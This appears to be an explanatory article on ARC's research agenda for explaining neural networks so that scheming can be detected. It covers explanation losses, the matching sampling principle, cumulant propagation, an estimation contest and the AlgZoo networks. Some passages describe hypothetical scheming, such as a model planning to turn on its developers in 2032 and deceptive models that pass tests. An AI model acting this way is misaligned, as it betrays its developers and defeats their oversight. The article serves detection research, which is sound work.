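One commenter argued that gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, already solves a problem like capacity allocation. Developers set up the learning problem, reduce the loss, and get a network with a sensible mixture of general rules and memorised facts, without having to specify which to use where. Someone who had never seen this work might object that no network has enough parameters to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, and might ask how training could lead the network to compress these facts into a general rule but memorise "Obama" after "Barack".

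The commenter hoped that an explanation loss could work in parallel with training and produce the same mixture. It would treat a fact as an axiom only to the extent that the network did. A model that deceives people intentionally has reasons for doing so and has not simply memorised the deception as a fact, so the explanation would have to include those reasons.

This answers the gravity example well. If the model stores the facts about apples and the Moon separately, the explanation can do the same, and the search does not need to rederive Newton's theory.

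Matolcsi did not think it worked for scheming. He was not very surprised that deep learning allocates capacity well if it roughly combines a preference for simplicity with evidence from the data, though he was still very surprised that it works in practice. But a preference for simplicity does not necessarily get rid of schemers. An explanation loss would have to ensure that scheming was always explained, even though scheming is irrelevant to the model's performance and does not make anything simpler. It would also have to avoid spending compute on everything else that is irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi could not see how a loss could do both.

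Matolcsi's objection is stronger for some kinds of scheming than for others. If a model gives good answers in training because it wants power, that motive helps produce the answers, so a detailed enough explanation of the model's low loss would have to include it. But a model might also plan to turn on its developers once it detects that the year is 2032. What it will do then doesn't affect its training loss, so describing the plan would not improve an explanation's score under an explanation loss that copies training.

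### Explaining everything the model learned

In his 2026 reply, Christiano wrote that ARC no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation. He also thought that Matolcsi had been "going a bit out on a limb" in describing ARC's position, because ARC had no clear view on this in 2025.

The old estimator G(X|π) becomes a family of estimators, G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of compute available for estimating X. If X is random, such as the average output of a network with random weights, the estimate should be accurate even when π is empty. If X is highly structured, π has to explain the structure. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single π with roughly a trillion parameters that covers everything the network has learned. ARC would build this π as the network trains, without aiming at any particular question, and then use it to answer typical questions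 about the network.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contains an earlier formal statement of much the same idea, with an example of what belongs in π and what can be left to the estimator. A circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A crude calculation gives a 50% chance that it outputs 1, but the true figure is about 49%. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output and that, purely by chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. π should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because that is structure. It should leave out the 49% figure, which has no reason behind it and which the estimator can find by checking all 1,024 cases.

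If the estimator has time for only 512 checks, it should count the results and assume that half of the remaining cases give 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from running 512 random inputs through the circuit. With 1,024 checks the error disappears. The estimator can work out the unexplained details with more compute, so ARC does not have to decide in advance which of them to explain.

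π could cheat if it simply contained the answer. To prevent this, ARC would judge π by how well it helps with randomly chosen questions. If it takes 100 bits to specify a question, there are about 10³⁰ questions, and a π of about the same size as the network has no room to list all the answers.

A carefully chosen question may require extra advice, so Christiano allows n more bits of it for a question of n bits. Choosing one question from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, which is negligible compared with a trillion parameters. But a question about how often a catastrophe detector would raise the alarm has to include the detector's program. If the detector is a large neural network, the extra advice could be as large as the explanation of the model. ARC's plans therefore still include the detector, but it becomes another thing that has to be explained.

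The new approach answers Matolcsi's point about scheming more directly than the comparison with gradient descent did. If π covers everything the network has learned, it has to cover a learned plan for 2032, even if the plan never affected the training loss. The gravity example is also much less persuasive under this approach, because π describes how the network stores and uses its facts about apples and the Moon, and the theory that connects them is not in the network.

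### Telling structure from chance

ARC now has to distinguish learned structure, which belongs in π, from unstructured detail, which it can leave to computation. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC calls this distinction subtle. It wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but expects the model's behaviour to contain an exponential amount of unstructured detail. The distinction is easy to make for the circuit because ARC stipulated which part was due to chance, but nobody has labelled the parts of a real network this way.

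ARC's best guess is that structure can be described through certain kinds of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a string of a million random bits, that is about a million bits, even though the phrase "a million random bits" conveys everything important about the string. A related measure, sophistication, is meant to count only the important part. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For the random string, the set can be all million-bit strings, which a tiny program can specify. Similarly, π might describe a set of networks in which the trained network is typical. The estimator could then treat the remaining details as random.

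The shortest description of a network may be too slow to use. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to reproduce the network. But running that program means training AlphaZero again. Winer suggests that π might need to be a series of programs, each longer and faster to run than the last. He admits that many of his thoughts on this part of the agenda are half-baked.

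π must also record some results of chance. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. Nothing in that network's structure explains the high average, but it is not an accident, because the process selected for it. ARC says that π should include this fact and that the estimator will have to accept it without verification. Real training also selects networks, favouring those whose outputs look good to people, so treating all such effects as accidents could leave something dangerous out of π.

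### A larger explanation

Christiano's approach avoids a difficult choice but requires much more work. Under the 2025 plan, the search could skip anything the loss ranked as unimportant. In its replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC now says it does not expect ever to drop fine detail to handle larger models. It would instead use more compute, and it is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

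ARC seems to have raised the alignment tax it would accept beyond a small percentage of training compute. Later in 2025, it wrote that a tax of 100%, which would double the compute needed, was a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. A company in a close race with its competitors might disagree.

ARC may also be unable to keep the tax that low. It conjectures that every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that needs about as much compute, but Matolcsi feared it could need far more. In its 2022 post on explaining model behaviour, ARC had called finding sufficiently specific explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple, intuitive reason to think it was feasible. The new approach relies on this step even more, and Christiano gives it less than even odds.

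Someone also has to choose what to ask once π exists. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete account of a network's computation would not show which distinctions matter for alignment. For example, following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on facts outside the model. Under the 2025 plan, misjudging what mattered could have left the danger out of π altogether. ARC could now correct the question without repeating the whole search, but it would still have to realise that it had asked the wrong one.

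Christiano says that a form of capacity allocation remains, because ARC must still choose which facts about the data to learn, and these should be roughly the ones the AI has learned. The gravity problem could return here, because ARC prefers simpler facts, and one law is simpler than a long list of falling objects. But the comparison with gradient descent works better for facts about the data than it did for explanations. ARC would learn these facts with ordinary machine learning methods, so there is some reason to expect that it would not learn much deeper facts than the AI did. ARC also would not need these facts to detect scheming, because it relies on π for that.

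## Tests on small networks

Matolcsi said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found a single method that explained several different networks on several different algorithmic tasks, and would begin to hope that it could also work on networks trained on real data. If ARC explained only networks that do one task, he would still be impressed, but he would want to study the details before becoming much more optimistic about explanations in general.

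The single task he had in mind was finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC wanted to explain why small networks trained on this task do well, and to deduce their accuracy, which sampling could then confirm. In principle, everything about such a network has an explanation. The network and the correct procedure are both algorithms, so if they agree on 85% of lists, that is a mathematical fact.

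In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi wrote that he was "somewhat on board" with these tasks as a warm-up. But he feared that they did not address his main worries, which were how to handle empirical regularities and whether explanations would help with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) or low probability estimation (LPE) in a realistic model. Success would leave those questions open, but failure would be hard to excuse because ARC had chosen the tasks to make explanation as easy as possible.

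### The matching sampling principle

When Matolcsi wrote his post, ARC had no agreed standard for how good an explanation had to be. Later in 2025 it adopted one, the matching sampling principle (MSP). This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation π, at most a constant factor larger than the network, that lets an estimator approximate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time.

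Suppose someone runs a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of M's output. The estimator has to meet the same two bounds, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor":

- running time ≤ O(Time(M) / ε²)
- average squared error ≤ ε² × Var(M)

For example, if ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and its typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation. The estimator must be at least as accurate in about the same time, for every choice of ε.

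The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. A network takes n bits as input, and a crude calculation suggests that its average output is 0. If someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation of the pattern should answer 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs have been tested and there is no reason to assume that the others are similar. For n = 20, that is about 0.0001. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short reason, but the estimator must be given that reason before it can answer 1.

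ARC wants an estimate that does not depend on the model behaving as well elsewhere as it did in 100 tests, because a deceptive model would pass those tests too. This requirement seems perverse when the sampled answer is probably right. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to assume that they generally do. It may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about the rest.

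The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is a random bit, shows how an explanation can replace sampling. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. If the explanation π includes this repeated input, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

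ARC's safety plan depends on the "train and explain" version of the principle, in which every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that produces π in a similar amount of time, or formally, Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). This bound allows any constant factor, so an E that always took ten times as long as training would satisfy the conjecture and still be too expensive for most developers.

### Networks with random weights

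ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. In the main experiments this function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, and the task was to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

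Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, ending with the average output. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a simple way, but applying ReLU does not, so the method replaces ReLU with a polynomial approximation. It also drops all cumulants above some order K, apart from a few corrections.

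Dropping them does little harm in a wide random network, because different neurons in a layer are only weakly correlated. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer (the width). This depends on treating a neuron's relationship with itself separately, because that relationship does not weaken as the network gets wider. When the team removed the corrections for this, the error stopped shrinking with width.

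One run through a network of width n takes about n² operations, so sampling needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only time of order n/ε². The proof covers networks with independent random weights and a fixed number of layers, as the width grows. It also requires the activation function to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not, and ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The team believes the result extends to functions like ReLU.

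The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of the method had about 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons don't measure running time, much of which the team's code spends on minor steps that the team has not yet optimised.

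The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well, which matters for LPE. The team estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. The method's typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many sampled runs would usually include no such event, so sampling would put the probability at zero.

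This is good evidence that deduction can beat sampling, the usual way of measuring a network's average performance. But random weights contain no learned structure, so the explanation π is empty. The result therefore tests only the estimator, not whether anyone can find or use an explanation. The team also trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, using the mechanistic estimate of the error instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees hold only for random networks.

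### A contest for better estimators

In May 2026, ARC opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on these algorithms. It ran the contest with AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

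In Phase 1, by contrast, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, methods like cumulant propagation could not compete. It reports that the error of ARC's own third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and then 11.8 with successive doublings of depth, and that the method was unstable at a depth of 32. Some entrants used mechanistic estimates in a supporting role. One used them to correct a sampling estimate and reduced its error by a factor of 2.4. The survey could not cover the entries at the top of the leaderboard because their creators had published nothing.

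Fast growth is consistent with a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, which makes the bound 512 times larger for K = 3.

For Phase 2, which offered another $100,000, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. L/n is then 1/64, as in the four-layer experiments where ARC's method did well. A win for a mechanistic method would therefore be little evidence of how such methods perform on the deeper networks of Phase 1. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. All the networks in both phases are untrained, so no result could meet either of Matolcsi's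 tests.

### Trained networks with up to 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is much closer to what Matolcsi asked for, and it draws partly on his work. It is a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters each, which ARC trained on four kinds of algorithmic task. ARC had spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number, and described three of them in detail.

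The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads a list of two numbers, so its task is to identify the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC showed that how strongly the network favors one position over the other follows a linear rule within each of six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore errs only when the numbers are almost the same, and the share of inputs for which this happens gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 12,900. This calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

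ARC also has a stricter test for a full understanding, called surprise accounting. ARC counts, in bits, every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, then adds whatever remains surprising about the result. The total should not exceed the bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, and ARC thought it plausible that training had applied about that much optimisation.

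Checking regions one by one becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with depth. The second network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. This network is the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

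The third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For instance, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. These quantities help with the task. Leaving out each number in the list 3, 9, 5, 7 in turn gives maximums of 9, 7, 9 and 9, and the one that differs, 7, is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

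But knowing a good way to do the task does not explain why the trained network succeeds on 95.3% of lists. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC could not untangle, and ARC had no way to track the errors in its approximations, so it could not deduce the accuracy. By contrast, sampling 10,000 random lists is enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC said that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones, would be a major research breakthrough.

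ARC challenged other researchers to do this for the 432-parameter network. Because one estimate could be close by luck, it suggested making many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. A method's average squared error across the copies could then be compared with that of sampling with the same amount of computation.

In the summer of 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that a tool called ATLAS had already done it. According to a summary written by an AI model, ATLAS had computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, the same figure that sampling gave, and had achieved similar results on other tasks, such as finding the median. Matolcsi wanted this kind of generality.

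The summary does not show that ATLAS passes ARC's test. It gives no comparison of error against computation and no results for altered copies of the network, and the code was private. The exact match is also a reason for caution, because a sampled figure includes some random error and an independent calculation from the weights should differ from it slightly. A tool that sorted the mistakes in one set of samples into categories and added them up again would match the sampled figure exactly without calculating anything from the weights.

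As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog listed no solution of its own. ARC has succeeded on two very small trained networks, both for the same task, and it analysed both largely by hand. These results don't meet even the easier of Matolcsi's two tests, because he was asking about a method, and the method that worked for 32 parameters did not extend to 432. ARC regards this kind of analysis as a warm-up for an automatic method it has not yet built.

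### The cost of finding an explanation

Christiano shares some of Matolcsi's worry about the resources needed to find explanations, and considers this the riskier part of ARC's bet. He is hopeful because mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so it might find their explanations too, if somebody knew how to set up the search. He still puts the chance of this below 50%, and the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

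AlgZoo is only weak evidence against this hope, because the researchers who failed to explain what gradient descent had found were working by hand. Christiano hopes to find explanations by automated search, which nobody has yet run successfully on a network like this.

ARC's main attempt at such a search uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation should fail here because training can make the high-order cumulants large. ARC instead wants π to record the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and in 2025 it believed it could learn these coefficients during training. Turning them into an estimate requires summing an infinite series, and ARC had then only partly worked out how to do this fast enough. It acknowledged that even a full solution would cover a fairly narrow case.

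Winer wrote in 2026 that good toy examples of turning structure into advice for an estimator would be "a huge win", and that continued failure to fully understand even one would be "a huge red flag".

Even when a short explanation exists, it may be impossible to find once the network is trained. If someone scrambled the weights with indistinguishability obfuscation, a kind of perfect scrambling that most cryptographers believe is possible, the original program might still explain the network, but no efficient search could recover it.

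ARC tries to get around this problem by letting E watch the training. E receives the same random numbers as T and can follow every step, so if T writes a clear program and then scrambles it, E can copy the program before the scrambling starts. This handles obfuscation that happens during training, but ordinary training may never produce a clear version to copy. E would then have to recognise structure as it builds up over many small changes to the weights, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself.

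Obfuscation has probably not held ARC back so far. Nobody tried to hide anything in the 432-parameter network, and ARC can train similar networks and record every step. A more likely obstacle is that ARC does not yet know what to record or how an estimator should use it.

Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that because ARC is now making a specific bet that could turn out to be wrong, there is a significant probability that if ARC fails, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. That would be roughly between February and August 2027.
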